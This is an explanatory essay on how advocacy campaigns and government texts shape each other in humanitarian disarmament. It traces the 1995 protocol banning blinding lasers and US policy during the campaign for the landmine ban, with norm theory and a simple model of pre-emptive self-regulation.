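# How advocacy campaigns and government policy documents shape each other: landmines, cluster munitions, autonomous weapons and frontier AI

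## Treaties, policy documents and campaigns: the terms of the question

Humanitarian disarmament is the effort to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people, rather than their effect on the balance of power between states. Governments adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons in 1995, a treaty against anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and another against cluster munitions in 2008. Each time, non-governmental organizations (NGOs) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that looks after the laws of war, had lobbied for the rule. Since 2013 the coalition Stop Killer Robots has asked for a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Over the same decades governments have published their own documents on these weapons, such as Pentagon directives, export moratoria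 and joint declarations. Since 2023 a similar exchange between campaigners and governments has developed around frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and companies have published promises too.

People disagree about what campaigns achieve. Campaigns may build pressure until states accept a binding rule, or they may mostly lead governments and companies to write milder limits for themselves, which those governments and companies can drop later and which weaken the case for a binding rule in the meantime. Telling the two outcomes apart in a given case requires knowing who can revoke each text.

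### Who can undo which text

| Text | Who makes it | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | States negotiate it, then each decides whether to join | A member gives formal notice and waits out a set period |
| Protocol | Members of a parent treaty add it as an annex, and each accepts it separately | As for a treaty, one protocol at a time |
| Statute | A national legislature | The legislature repeals or amends it |
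| Directive or memo | A department, minister or head of government | The same office, or its next occupant, signs a replacement |
| Moratorium | A government suspends export, production or use | It expires, or the government lifts it; if a legislature wrote it into law, the legislature must act |
| Political declaration | Several governments jointly | Any of them stops following it, without breaking the law |
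| Voluntary commitment | A company, often at a government's request | The company rewrites or withdraws it |

Treaties, protocols and statutes are binding rules, meaning a state or company cannot escape them simply by making an announcement. Binding rules are not necessarily permanent. A state can leave the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), for instance, by giving a year's notice, although if it is at war when the year runs out, it stays bound until the fighting ends. A treaty also binds only its members. A directive binds the officials and soldiers under the office that issued it, who can face discipline for ignoring it, but it does not bind the office itself.

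A more binding text does not necessarily last longer. A government directive can remain in effect after the administration that wrote it leaves office, and states can withdraw from a treaty.

### The CCW and the way around it

Most of the weapons talks began in the CCW. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that it is a framework convention, in which the parent treaty covers weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, and five protocols set the rules on particular weapons. A state must accept at least two protocols to join. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it.

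The CCW works by consensus, so in practice a single objecting state can block either the content of a rule or the earlier mandate to begin negotiating one. The convention had 128 parties in November 2026, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Midway through that month's conference, the campaign's own tally in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* listed 98 supporting states; Jurist describes them more cautiously as supporting negotiations or open to them. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the members settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They put off deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

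There is a serious case for negotiating weapons rules by consensus. The rules matter most for the states that own the weapons, and those states are more likely to take part, and to obey the result, if they cannot be outvoted.

Governments can instead negotiate a ban outside the CCW. A few governments invited others to do so in the Ottawa Process, which produced the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and the Oslo Process, which produced the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Under the Ottawa rules, states that didn't share the aim could watch but not vote, and a two-thirds majority could settle a point if consensus failed. NGOs attended the negotiations. No state had a veto, so a state that disliked the text stayed out of the treaty. Petrova (2019) points out in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* that both treaties rapidly changed what states regarded as acceptable, even though the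 United States, Russia and China opposed them.

### How norms spread, and who resists them

Campaigners want governments to sign treaties, but they also want armies to think of a weapon as something one does not use. Political scientists call such a shared expectation a norm, whether or not it is written into law. Much of the later work on norms starts from Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity, and suggest that one can be detected when people who depart from it feel they have to justify themselves. Their example is the United States, which kept explaining why it needed landmines in Korea. They argue that it would have had nothing to explain if there had been no norm against mines. They deliberately keep this test separate from whether anyone's conduct has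 changed, because otherwise one could not ask whether norms change conduct.

In their account, a norm has a life cycle. It emerges when "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about how states ought to behave, persuade a first group of governments, usually from inside an organization. Their standard example is Henry Dunant, the Geneva banker whose experience of the battle of Solferino in 1859 led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. After a tipping point, the norm cascades, and other governments adopt it less because of the arguments than because they want to conform, look legitimate and think well of themselves. If the process runs to its end, people internalize the norm and stop debating it, as few now debate whether women should vote.

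Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put the tipping point at no less than a third of all states. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty countries, roughly a third of those then existing, and about forty-eight more adopted it over the next twenty years. Which states adopt the norm also matters. A "critical state" is one without which the norm cannot achieve its aim, so a country that makes landmines counts for more than one that never had any.

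They admit that they have no theory of why tipping happens, and many norms never reach that point. The threshold fits the CCW only loosely. The 98 states that backed a negotiation there are about half the countries in the world, but backing a negotiation commits a state to much less than giving up a weapon does, and the critical states were among those objecting.

Classic theories of international relations looked almost only at states, according to Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito's *Building and Sustaining the Ecosystem of Transnational Advocacy*. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) turned to transnational advocacy networks, which are loose alliances of NGOs, sympathetic officials, foundations and journalists who share values and trade information. These networks can rarely force a powerful state to do anything, but their members can publish testimony, find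 vivid symbols and recruit stronger allies. They can also hold a government to its own earlier words, a tactic Keck and Sikkink call accountability politics, which is why campaigners read policy documents so closely.

Richard Price, writing about landmines in the same year, added the idea of grafting, in which campaigners attach a new taboo to an old one, since they rarely invent one from nothing. Opponents of landmines likened them to chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, which also kill indiscriminately and escape their users' control. Campaigners later described cluster munitions as effectively landmines. Grafting works best when the new weapon visibly does what the old taboo forbids.

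These accounts focus more on the people pushing for a norm than on those resisting it. Alan Bloomfield (2016) called the latter "norm antipreneurs" and argued that they usually have the advantage, because they are defending existing arrangements and benefit from delay. Consensus rules also favour them. But a state can resist a binding rule and still give way to the norm. Adam Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* traces 25 years in which successive US administrations gradually accepted the campaigners' description of landmines while refusing to endorse the treaty, until in 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would adopt almost all of the ban. Officials who had publicly accepted the humanitarian argument found it harder to keep acting against it.

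### Four ways campaigns and documents affect each other

When a campaign report and a government document on the same weapon appear close together, the connection between them could be any of these:

- **Campaigners use the document.** They cite it as a precedent (if this government can do without the weapon, so can others) or attack it as a target.
- **Officials take over the campaign's language,** and with it, perhaps, some of the campaign's definition of the problem.
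- **The government or company is heading off a stronger rule.** This is pre-emptive self-regulation. It differs from a pre-emptive ban, which is a prohibition that states adopt before a weapon is in use.
- **The officials had reasons of their own,** such as settling a quarrel between departments or telling engineers what they may build. The document only looks like a reply.

More than one can be true. Officials may write a directive for internal reasons and find campaigners quoting it against them within the week.

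The order of events is the easiest evidence to get and the easiest to misread. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, two days after a Human Rights Watch report called for a ban, but two days is far too short to draft and clear a directive. The order of events can't prove an explanation, though it can rule some out, since a government can't respond to a report that nobody has yet written or leaked.

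Drafting history is much better evidence. Dated drafts, minutes and interviews show when the work started and what worried the people doing it. But governments seldom release the drafts, and officials have some incentive to remember the work's origin as principled.

Borrowed wording is informative when the words are distinctive. If a ministry's policy uses "meaningful human control", the campaigners' standard for autonomous weapons, someone in the ministry has been following the campaigners' arguments. The word "responsible" is too common to show this. A refusal to borrow can be equally informative. The Pentagon's 2012 directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it kept that phrase in 2023, when diplomats had been using the campaigners' alternative for years. Campaigners and humanitarian organisations also borrow from governments. The campaign and the ICRC both adopted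 a definition of autonomy, selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, that had appeared in official US doctrine.

Finally, a government's conduct after the pressure ends is evidence of its motive. A government that limited itself only to avoid a treaty has little reason to continue when no treaty is coming, while one that thinks the weapon useless or wrong will probably continue anyway. This is the most direct test, but it can take decades, and a new administration may scrap a policy for reasons unrelated to the campaign.

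### When self-restraint pays

Economists studying polluters worked out the logic of heading off a rule. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models bargains between a regulator and a polluter under the threat of legislation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that restrain themselves so that citizens won't find it worth organizing to demand a law. The account below drastically simplifies both.

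Suppose a binding rule would cost a government or company L, and that it will arrive with probability p. A voluntary policy costs V and changes the probability to q. Without the policy the expected cost is pL; with it, V + qL. The policy pays if

V < (p − q) × L

If p = 0.5, q = 0.3 and L = 100, the right-hand side is 20. A policy that costs 15 lowers the expected total from 50 to 45, so it is worth adopting, while one that costs 25 raises it to 55.

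There is some evidence that firms behave this way. In the working version of their article, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) found that releases of seventeen toxic chemicals whose release US law did not then restrict fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, the study's proxy for the threat of regulation. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, also derived a free-rider problem in industries with many firms, where each firm would like the others to pay for the restraint that prevents regulation.

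The policy can also backfire, because it may set a precedent that raises q above p. With q = 0.6 the right-hand side becomes −10, and even a free policy is a mistake, because it raises the expected cost from 50 to 60. Thomas Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003) gives an example. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol committed governments to halve production of CFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, by 1999. The next year DuPont, the leading producer, volunteered to stop making them by that date, and in 1990 governments amended the protocol to require a complete phase-out by 2000. Many observers credited DuPont, whose offer had shown regulators that substitutes were affordable. DuPont was ahead in making those substitutes, so the rule benefited it. L was negative, and DuPont wanted to make the rule more likely. When a government gives up a weapon and its army manages well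 without it, campaigners can likewise argue that other governments could give it up.

The argument applies differently to states than to firms. No legislature stands above the United States, and inside the CCW it can hold p close to zero by objecting. The threat has to come from a treaty that others make elsewhere, and L is then the burden of being outside that treaty, such as allies refusing to take part in operations with the banned weapon, or years of having to justify oneself. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003), p depends on the political contest over the law, so the actor writing the voluntary policy may also be lobbying against the law. The effect on q can be measured too, and the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found that modest voluntary programs reduced the demand for law.

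Lyon observes that voluntary programs sponsored by the US government tend to appear when the threat of mandatory measures is weak, so a program does not by itself prove that such a threat existed. The Clinton administration turned to subsidies and voluntary programs after it abandoned its proposed energy tax in 1993, because it couldn't get anything stronger.

A government that restrains itself only to avoid a binding rule should relax when the threat of that rule fades. If p falls to 0.1 in the example above, even a policy that removed all the remaining risk of a rule costing 100 a year would save an expected 10 a year. The government spends 15 a year to maintain the policy, so it would do better to stop. Maxwell and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the voluntary step is binding, as when a firm builds cleaner equipment into its factory. Most directives and company promises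 are not binding in this way. Campaigners who realize this will keep pressing for the treaty, which keeps q close to p, so a policy that is easy to revoke should also be worse at preventing a rule.

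## Blinding lasers, 1986 to 1995: a ban adopted before the weapon was used

The Red Cross, Sweden and Switzerland began pressing for a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, and the United States opposed one until the summer of 1995. On 1 September 1995 the US Defense Department renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. Six weeks later, on 13 October, the members of the CCW banned such weapons in a new Protocol IV, which borrowed part of its wording from the American policy.

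### Nine years of groundwork

Armies have used lasers since the 1960s to measure the distance to a target. Even a low-power beam can blind, because the eye focuses it onto the retina, and binoculars make the injury worse by gathering more light. By the mid-1970s American companies had military contracts to build lasers as weapons.

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In 1986 it tried again, with Switzerland, at the International Conference of the Red Cross, where governments meet the Red Cross societies. Their draft resolution would have declared it illegal to use lasers against people. Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who worked on the issue throughout, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few states that wanted the weapons objected and that most of the others thought such weapons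 were science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons.

The legal question was whether blinding a soldier causes "unnecessary suffering", which the laws of war prohibit. In September 1988 US Army lawyers concluded that it does not. They reasoned that many other wounds also last beyond the end of a war, and that a laser injury was more humane than the injuries comparable weapons cause.

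The ICRC held four expert meetings between June 1989 and April 1991. It called the third largely because states opposed to any rule kept arguing that it is better to be blind than dead. Peters (1996) reports in *Blinding Laser Weapons* that weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of their casualties, and that about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. These figures undercut the argument, because for most soldiers the alternative to being blinded was a wound they might recover from. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding, but most participants favoured a new CCW protocol.

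The opportunity to ban blinding lasers came in 1993, when France requested the first conference to review the CCW, which governments wanted mainly to tighten the rules on mines. Sweden pressed until they left room for other proposals, then suggested banning the use of lasers to damage eyesight. The ICRC wanted a broader ban on blinding by any means as a method of warfare, which several governments refused to accept. By January 1995 twenty-five states supported a laser protocol. Only the United States opposed having one at all, but under the CCW's consensus practice a single objection could block it.

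### The American reversal

In February 1995 President Clinton rejected a request from three members of Congress to support a ban, saying a ban would divert attention from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing because the three were leading campaigners against landmines.

The weapons became harder to dismiss that spring. At an arms fair, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and in May Human Rights Watch (1995) described ten American laser weapon programmes. Doswald-Beck credits that report, the press coverage and the ICRC's contacts with prompting a high-level Pentagon review. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry in favour of a ban.

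Meanwhile, on 31 August, the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for its most advanced portable laser weapon, the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), the first step in a plan to buy about 2,500. The next day Perry announced that the department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations to ban them. He spent most of the rest of his short statement defending the military's other lasers.

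Human Rights Watch welcomed the change, but wrote later that month in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) that officials seemed to have worded the policy so that every existing programme could continue. The Army classed the LCMS as a weapon against sensors, so it arguably fell outside the policy. The suspicion was reasonable, but it was wrong about the LCMS. On 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were settling the protocol's text, the deputy secretary of defense cancelled the programme, and a Pentagon spokesman explained that it did not fit under the new prohibition.

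### What the protocol bans

Doswald-Beck writes that the Pentagon's policy wording "heavily influenced" the protocol's first article. The drafts support her claim, although the idea of banning a weapon by its design was older than the policy.

| Text | Date in 1995 | Laser weapons covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chairman's draft | January | Those "primarily designed to blind", with "permanently" in brackets because delegates had not settled it |
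| Pentagon policy | 1 September | Those "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" |
| US proposal in Vienna | 27 September | Nearly the same words as the policy |
| Protocol IV | 13 October | Those "specifically designed" to blind unenhanced vision permanently, as their only combat function or as one of several |

The American wording narrowed the draft to protect only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, so a weapon built only to blind people looking through gunsights could fall outside the ban. Delegates also disagreed about the word "specifically". The Americans said it covered a weapon with blinding as one of its functions, the French read it as "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the American explanation into the article, which ruled out the narrower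 French reading. Austria won a ban on transferring the weapons to others. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections.

A ban based on a weapon's design would not stop a soldier from deliberately blinding someone with a range finder. France, Germany and many other states therefore wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, and France called the practice a perversion. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges. Germany replied that delegates should worry about the victims, and proposed prohibiting orders to blind. China thought this too weak because it would not cover a soldier who acted without orders. The compromise required states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when using any laser, including training their troops.

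Several things stayed lawful:

- **Range finders and target designators,** even when they blind someone incidentally.
- **Lasers that attack optical equipment.** Doswald-Beck argues that this exemption can't cover binoculars, because the beam does them no harm and injures only the person holding them.
- **Dazzlers,** which blind people temporarily. The trouble is that any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one.
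- **Developing, making and storing** blinding lasers.

W. Hays Parks, the Army's leading expert on the law of war, later gave an insider's account in a legal memorandum. According to the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks on the Means and Methods of Warfare*, the United States defeated a push for a complete ban on lasers by stressing that lasers used for range finding and target designation help to spare civilians. This overstates the threat to those lasers, since the January draft already exempted incidental blinding. The American and British delegations actually defeated the general prohibition on blinding.

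Parks had also written the 1988 memorandum, and he kept most of its position. In a preliminary analysis of November 1995, he maintained that states had agreed only that mass blinding was illegal, not that blinding an individual soldier was. Two of the legislators who had campaigned for the ban protested to Defense Secretary Perry. He replied in May 1996 that the protocol and his own policy both prohibited using these weapons against individuals, a stricter reading of the protocol than that of the Pentagon's own lawyers.

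### Pressure or low military value?

The main accounts of how the ban came about are by Doswald-Beck and Peters, who worked for it and naturally emphasize the campaign. Plenty of evidence supports the alternative explanation, that the weapons were not worth keeping. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on them without fully fielding any. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and its operator may not be able to tell whether it has hit anyone. Perry found little support for blinding among senior officers, and his deputy undersecretary, Jan Lodal, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reported that the Pentagon's spokesman said the LCMS had little real value and needed too heavy a backpack. When the administration later sent the protocol to the U.S. Senate, it wrote that blinding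 lasers "are not needed by our military forces."

Some officials had opposed the weapons before the policy. Human Rights Watch reported that senior officials had stopped the experimental use of one laser in Somalia in early 1995 for "humane reasons". The Special Operations Command said it had withdrawn another, the Dazer, before Perry's announcement and not as a direct result of it, according to The Roanoke Times' *Laser Gun Blinds, Is Forbidden*.

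But low military value does not explain why the Pentagon, which had defended the lasers for years, changed its mind in the summer of 1995, or why the Army was still signing contracts the day before. The lasers had hardly become less useful between January and September. The campaign forced senior civilians to ask what the weapons were for, and nobody had a good answer. Low value does help to explain how far the ban went, because campaigners lost where the military valued a laser, as it did for attacking sensors.

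The United States had a third reason to want a treaty in particular. American soldiers relied heavily on optical equipment, and the Marine Corps worried that enemy lasers could blind anyone using it. A Pentagon policy could not stop Norinco's sales, but a treaty that China joined might. The Pentagon's spokesman described the talks as a chance to prevent the proliferation of a dangerous new weapon. The United States stood to gain from a rule that also bound its rivals, as DuPont did when it offered to stop making CFCs.

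### Has the ban held?

The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. It has no inspection system, and the Vienna conference left out a clause on consulting over compliance for lack of time. The evidence of compliance is therefore mostly that no violations are known. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, wrote that no signatory had violated the ban and that no state had used these weapons in armed conflict.

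It is doubtful that Protocol IV was adopted before anyone used blinding lasers, as is usually said. Human Rights Watch's September 1995 report quotes a US military intelligence center's judgment that laser eye injuries were "highly probable" in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. In a June 1997 document, the CIA counted more than 4,000 Iranian eye casualties from Iraqi lasers and concluded that Iraq had used some of those lasers to injure eyes. Britain also put a dazzling laser on warships in the early 1980s, which Doswald-Beck counts as a deployed blinding laser. If the CIA was right, the usual description is wrong, but Peters's more careful phrase, a ban before "widescale deployment", is still accurate.

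The best evidence that the rule has had some effect since 1995 is that some programmes ended. The United States dropped the LCMS, and there were signs by 1996 that Norinco had taken its laser off the market. Work on dazzling lasers continued. As the protocol took effect, Human Rights Watch (1998) asked the Pentagon how it would ensure that they did not blind anyone, and American forces later used them in Iraq.

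### A precedent for autonomous weapons?

The ban became useful to campaigners again when they turned to autonomous weapons. Stephen Goose, who had worked on the issue of blinding lasers at Human Rights Watch in 1995, names the ban in *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons* as a model for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, along with the landmine and cluster munition bans. In November 2015, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made the case for this precedent in detail to CCW delegates in *Precedent for Preemption*.

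The paper by Human Rights Watch and Harvard draws several parallels between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. In 1995, delegates worried that blinding lasers would spread to terrorists and repressive governments, and that a ban would hamper useful technology. They banned the weapons anyway, and the ban did not stop lasers from being used to guide missiles and correct eyesight. Delegates also disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited the weapons, but agreed that a specific rule would settle the matter. Above all, the ban showed that the CCW could prohibit a weapon still in development. Human Rights Watch and Harvard concede that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but they argue that this makes a ban more urgent.

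Crootof, a law professor, replied within weeks that the laser precedent makes a ban on autonomous weapons less likely. She combined her own study of past weapons bans with a similar one by Sean Watts to list twelve conditions that help a ban succeed. Most applied to blinding lasers. States knew exactly what they were giving up, the definition was narrow, and dazzlers could often do the same job. She found only one condition clearly met for autonomous weapons, an active campaign. The weapons were already in use, did some things that no human could, and had no agreed definition, and violations would be hard to detect. She still favoured regulating them and supported the proposed CCW working group. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer later advised the autonomous weapons campaign not to copy its earlier models too closely.

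The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a weapon can be dangerous enough to need a ban but too useful for states to accept one. On whether states will agree to a ban, Crootof has the better argument, and Human Rights Watch's own work supports her. In 1995 it argued that blinding lasers had very limited military use. Campaigners could hardly say the same of autonomous weapons, which they later compared to gunpowder and nuclear arms.

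Perry's policy shaped the content of the binding rule rather than replacing it. The policy endorsed the negotiations, and the treaty followed within weeks. Because the Pentagon had already written its own limits, it brought a ready definition to Vienna, and its delegation kept out the general prohibition on blinding that France and Germany wanted. The policy also had to last longer than anyone might have expected in 1995, since the United States did not join the protocol until 2009.

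## Landmines, 1991 to 1999

The conference that banned blinding lasers in October 1995 had met mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, but it ended without an agreement on them. In Ottawa in December 1997, 121 governments signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Few soldiers had ever seen a blinding laser, but at least 44 countries had made landmines, armies on every continent used them, and military lawyers considered them legal if soldiers laid them with care.

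### A cheap moratorium that other countries copied

Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign to ban landmines, recalled in *A Global Ban on Landmines* (1997), her speech at the treaty signing, that it began when a handful of organizations came together in late 1991 and early 1992. Their staff cleared mines and fitted artificial limbs, and they had concluded that neither would solve the problem while armies kept laying more mines. They formally launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. Williams wrote in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999) that most governments and militaries called a ban utopian.

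*Reversing the Gun Sights*, Richard Price's 1998 study of the campaign, explains how it made an ordinary weapon disreputable. Surgeons and human rights investigators collected figures from field hospitals on how many people mines injured and in how many countries. Campaigners accompanied the figures with photographs of amputees. They also likened mines to chemical weapons, a tactic Price called grafting. Then they asked each government to explain in public why it needed mines. Price thought this mattered a great deal because it moved the burden of proof from the critics to the armies.

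The first important government text became law on 23 October 1992, the same month the coalition launched. It was a one-year ban on exporting anti-personnel mines, which Patrick Leahy, a senator from Vermont who had been pressing the issue since about 1989, attached to the annual defense bill. Leahy told Jacqui Porth in an August 1997 interview for a US government journal that Congress passed the ban over strong Pentagon opposition. The coalition launched too late to have prompted the law, so the two had separate origins.

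The moratorium cost the United States very little. According to the U.S. Senate's *Landmine Moratorium Extension Act of 1993*, the government had licensed only $980,000 of commercial mine exports in the previous ten years and sold 109,129 mines through its military sales programme. The moratorium was valuable as an example to other countries. By July 1993 the European Parliament had called for a five-year export moratorium and France had stopped its own exports. Leahy's bill listed both as reasons for the United States to "continue to set an example" for three more years, and the Senate approved the extension by 100 votes to none. By May 1996, 32 other countries had joined the export moratorium. Some had few mines to sell, so joining also cost them little, but each new moratorium made it harder to describe mines as an ordinary product.

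### "Eventual elimination"

In September 1994 President Clinton called for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines in a speech to the UN General Assembly. Leahy, serving as a US delegate, introduced a resolution with the same goal, and the Assembly adopted it unanimously. Unanimity was possible because the resolution called only for "eventual" elimination, so a government could vote for it and keep its mines indefinitely.

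Campaigners and their allies in Congress quoted the goal and asked when it would be met. Leahy did this in a speech on 12 October 1995, *A National Campaign Against Landmines*, as the Vienna conference was ending. He called Clinton's UN address a "historic milestone" and compared it with what American diplomats had just done in Vienna, where, he said, each government wanted to get rid of mines except for the kind it used or the way it used them. In March 1995 Belgium had become the first country to outlaw mines. Austria had renounced their use, and France had announced that it would stop producing them. Leahy dwelt on Belgium because it regularly sent soldiers on peacekeeping missions, which made it a stronger model than a country with no troops abroad. Mines left behind after the fighting injure peacekeepers, so Belgium's ban could be presented as militarily sensible.

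The Senate had already gone further than the president. In August 1995 it voted 67 to 27 for a one-year moratorium on American use of mines, except in marked and monitored minefields along international borders (Los Angeles Times, *Senate OKs 1-Year Ban on Land Mines*). Clinton signed the moratorium into law in early 1996, and it was to start in February 1999. Leahy told Porth that it was meant to show that the army could manage without mines.

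### May 1996: a weak protocol and a new policy

The CCW negotiators resumed work on mines in Geneva and finished on 3 May 1996. Their amended Protocol II required armies to make every anti-personnel mine detectable, to keep long-lasting mines inside marked and guarded areas, and to fit mines scattered from aircraft or artillery with devices that destroy or disable them. The protocol allowed up to 10% of scattered mines to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and up to one in a thousand to still work after 120 days.

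This improved on the 1980 rules, but it banned few uses of mines that a careful army would want. Campaigners could now argue that the CCW itself was the obstacle, since two years of work under its consensus rule had produced so little. A speaker for Human Rights Watch (2011) described the Ottawa Process as a phoenix rising "from the ruins of the CCW".

Thirteen days after the protocol, Clinton announced a new American policy in *Remarks on the Antipersonnel Landmines Initiative* (1996). He promised to work for an international ban on the use of all anti-personnel mines, to be agreed "as soon as possible". He ordered the armed forces to stop using "dumb" mines, which stay live until someone sets them off or clears them, except in Korea and in training, and to destroy those not needed for these purposes by 1999. He let them keep "smart" mines, which destroy themselves within days, until an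 international ban took effect. He added that in any negotiation the United States would protect its right to use mines in Korea.

Clinton thanked Leahy, though he admitted that Leahy disagreed with his approach, and credited non-governmental organizations with putting mines at the top of the international agenda. This suggests that officials thought the groups had made a difference. Politicians thank people freely, but Clinton had little other reason to credit groups that were attacking his policy.

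Much of the argument then was about smart mines. Leahy told Porth in August 1997 that no mine is smart enough to tell a child from a soldier, and that most commanders would not march their own troops through a minefield trusting that the mines had switched themselves off. The next month Clinton said that the military had tested thousands of smart mines and that all had destroyed themselves on time except one, which was an hour late. If his figures were right, smart mines would not go on killing for decades, but they would still be as indiscriminate as any other mine for the few days they were active. Clinton had accepted the principle of banning them, because the worldwide ban he proposed would have covered smart mines too.

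### Canada sets a date

Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. About 70 countries came, and 48 agreed to a declaration calling for the "earliest possible conclusion" of a binding ban, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines*. They could not agree on a date, and the United States opposed setting one, as the Los Angeles Times' *Canada to Sponsor Global Ban on Land Mines by 2000* reported.

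In his closing speech Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, invited the governments present to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty. Williams recalled, in an account published by Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights, that the campaigners cheered and "the silence of the governments in the room was deafening". She said even governments that sincerely wanted a ban were horrified, because they had come to plan a treaty and now had fourteen months to produce one. *The Ottawa Process*, a study of the lessons for NGOs, adds that the UN secretary-general and the Red Cross endorsed the challenge at once, while many diplomats doubted it was wise to move so fast.

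Axworthy was using the campaigners' own method. The governments had just signed a text asking for a ban at the earliest possible moment, so they could hardly object to December 1997 without naming a later date.

The United States continued to support a ban in general terms. On 4 November 1996 its UN ambassador, Madeleine Albright, introduced a resolution with more than six dozen co-sponsors calling for an agreement to end the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Where to negotiate the agreement was still unresolved. Clinton settled the US position on this in January 1997 in *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-54*, a confidential order that has since been declassified.

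President Clinton chose to pursue a landmine ban in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that decides by consensus. According to a later U.S. Senate report, the administration reasoned that only a ban that included the major producers would do much humanitarian good, and that countries such as Russia and China would negotiate only where they could not be outvoted. Senator Patrick Leahy answered that any one country could veto anything the Conference tried to do, and that its members had not even agreed on a format for talks.

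The directive is unusually good evidence of how officials saw the campaign, because Clinton was not writing for the public:

- **On the Ottawa Process,** he noted the "strong views of many governments, as well as NGO support", and ordered that officials "not seek to dissuade" countries from joining it. The United States would speak well of it but could not accept its timetable.
- **On unilateral limits,** he made the export moratorium permanent and capped the American stockpile at its current level, in order to encourage other countries in the Geneva conference to do the same.
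- **On a fallback,** he ordered a review for late June. If Geneva had made little progress, the United States might work with Canada to steer the Ottawa Process toward something it could sign, such as a ban on exports with a cap on stockpiles.

The fallback would have replaced a ban with a milder rule, and it is the part of the directive that comes closest to an attempt to prevent the treaty. But Clinton meant the export ban and the cap to encourage a treaty, negotiated in a forum that suited the United States better, and did not present them as a substitute for one.

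The Geneva talks had produced no agreement by the summer. Meanwhile, the number of governments supporting a binding ban had grown from about fifty to over one hundred, according to the convention's official history, a brochure (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2017). Pressure also grew in the United States, where sixty senators, including every Vietnam combat veteran in the Senate, sponsored a bill to end new American mine deployments from 2000, though the president could delay this in Korea.

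In July 1997 Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation published *In its Own Words* (Human Rights Watch 1997), which drew on fifteen volumes of US Army documents about mine warfare. The Pentagon said it needed exceptions for Korea and for smart mines, and the campaigners replied with the Army's own record of what American mines had done in Korea and Vietnam. On 18 August the White House announced that the United States would join the treaty talks opening in Oslo on 1 September.

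### Why the United States left Oslo

The American delegation wanted several changes to the draft treaty:

- An exception for Korea, where it wished to go on using anti-personnel mines. DVIDS, a US military news service, reported this demand before the talks began.
- A transition period in which to develop substitutes. By the end of the talks this had absorbed the Korean demand, and the delegation was asking for about nine years, until 2006.
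- A definition of anti-personnel mines that left out those packed together with American anti-tank mines.
- Stricter verification, and an easier way to withdraw in wartime.

Any of the American proposals could have held up the whole text in Geneva, but at Oslo a two-thirds majority could settle a disputed point. Most of the governments there feared that one exception would lead to others. If the United States could keep mines in Korea, every country with a dangerous border would have a similar claim. According to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, the proposals caused a fuss but no substantive change to the final draft.

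Clinton withdrew the United States from the landmine talks on 17 September 1997, the day before the conference adopted the treaty. In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997), he said the safety of American soldiers was "a line that I simply cannot cross".

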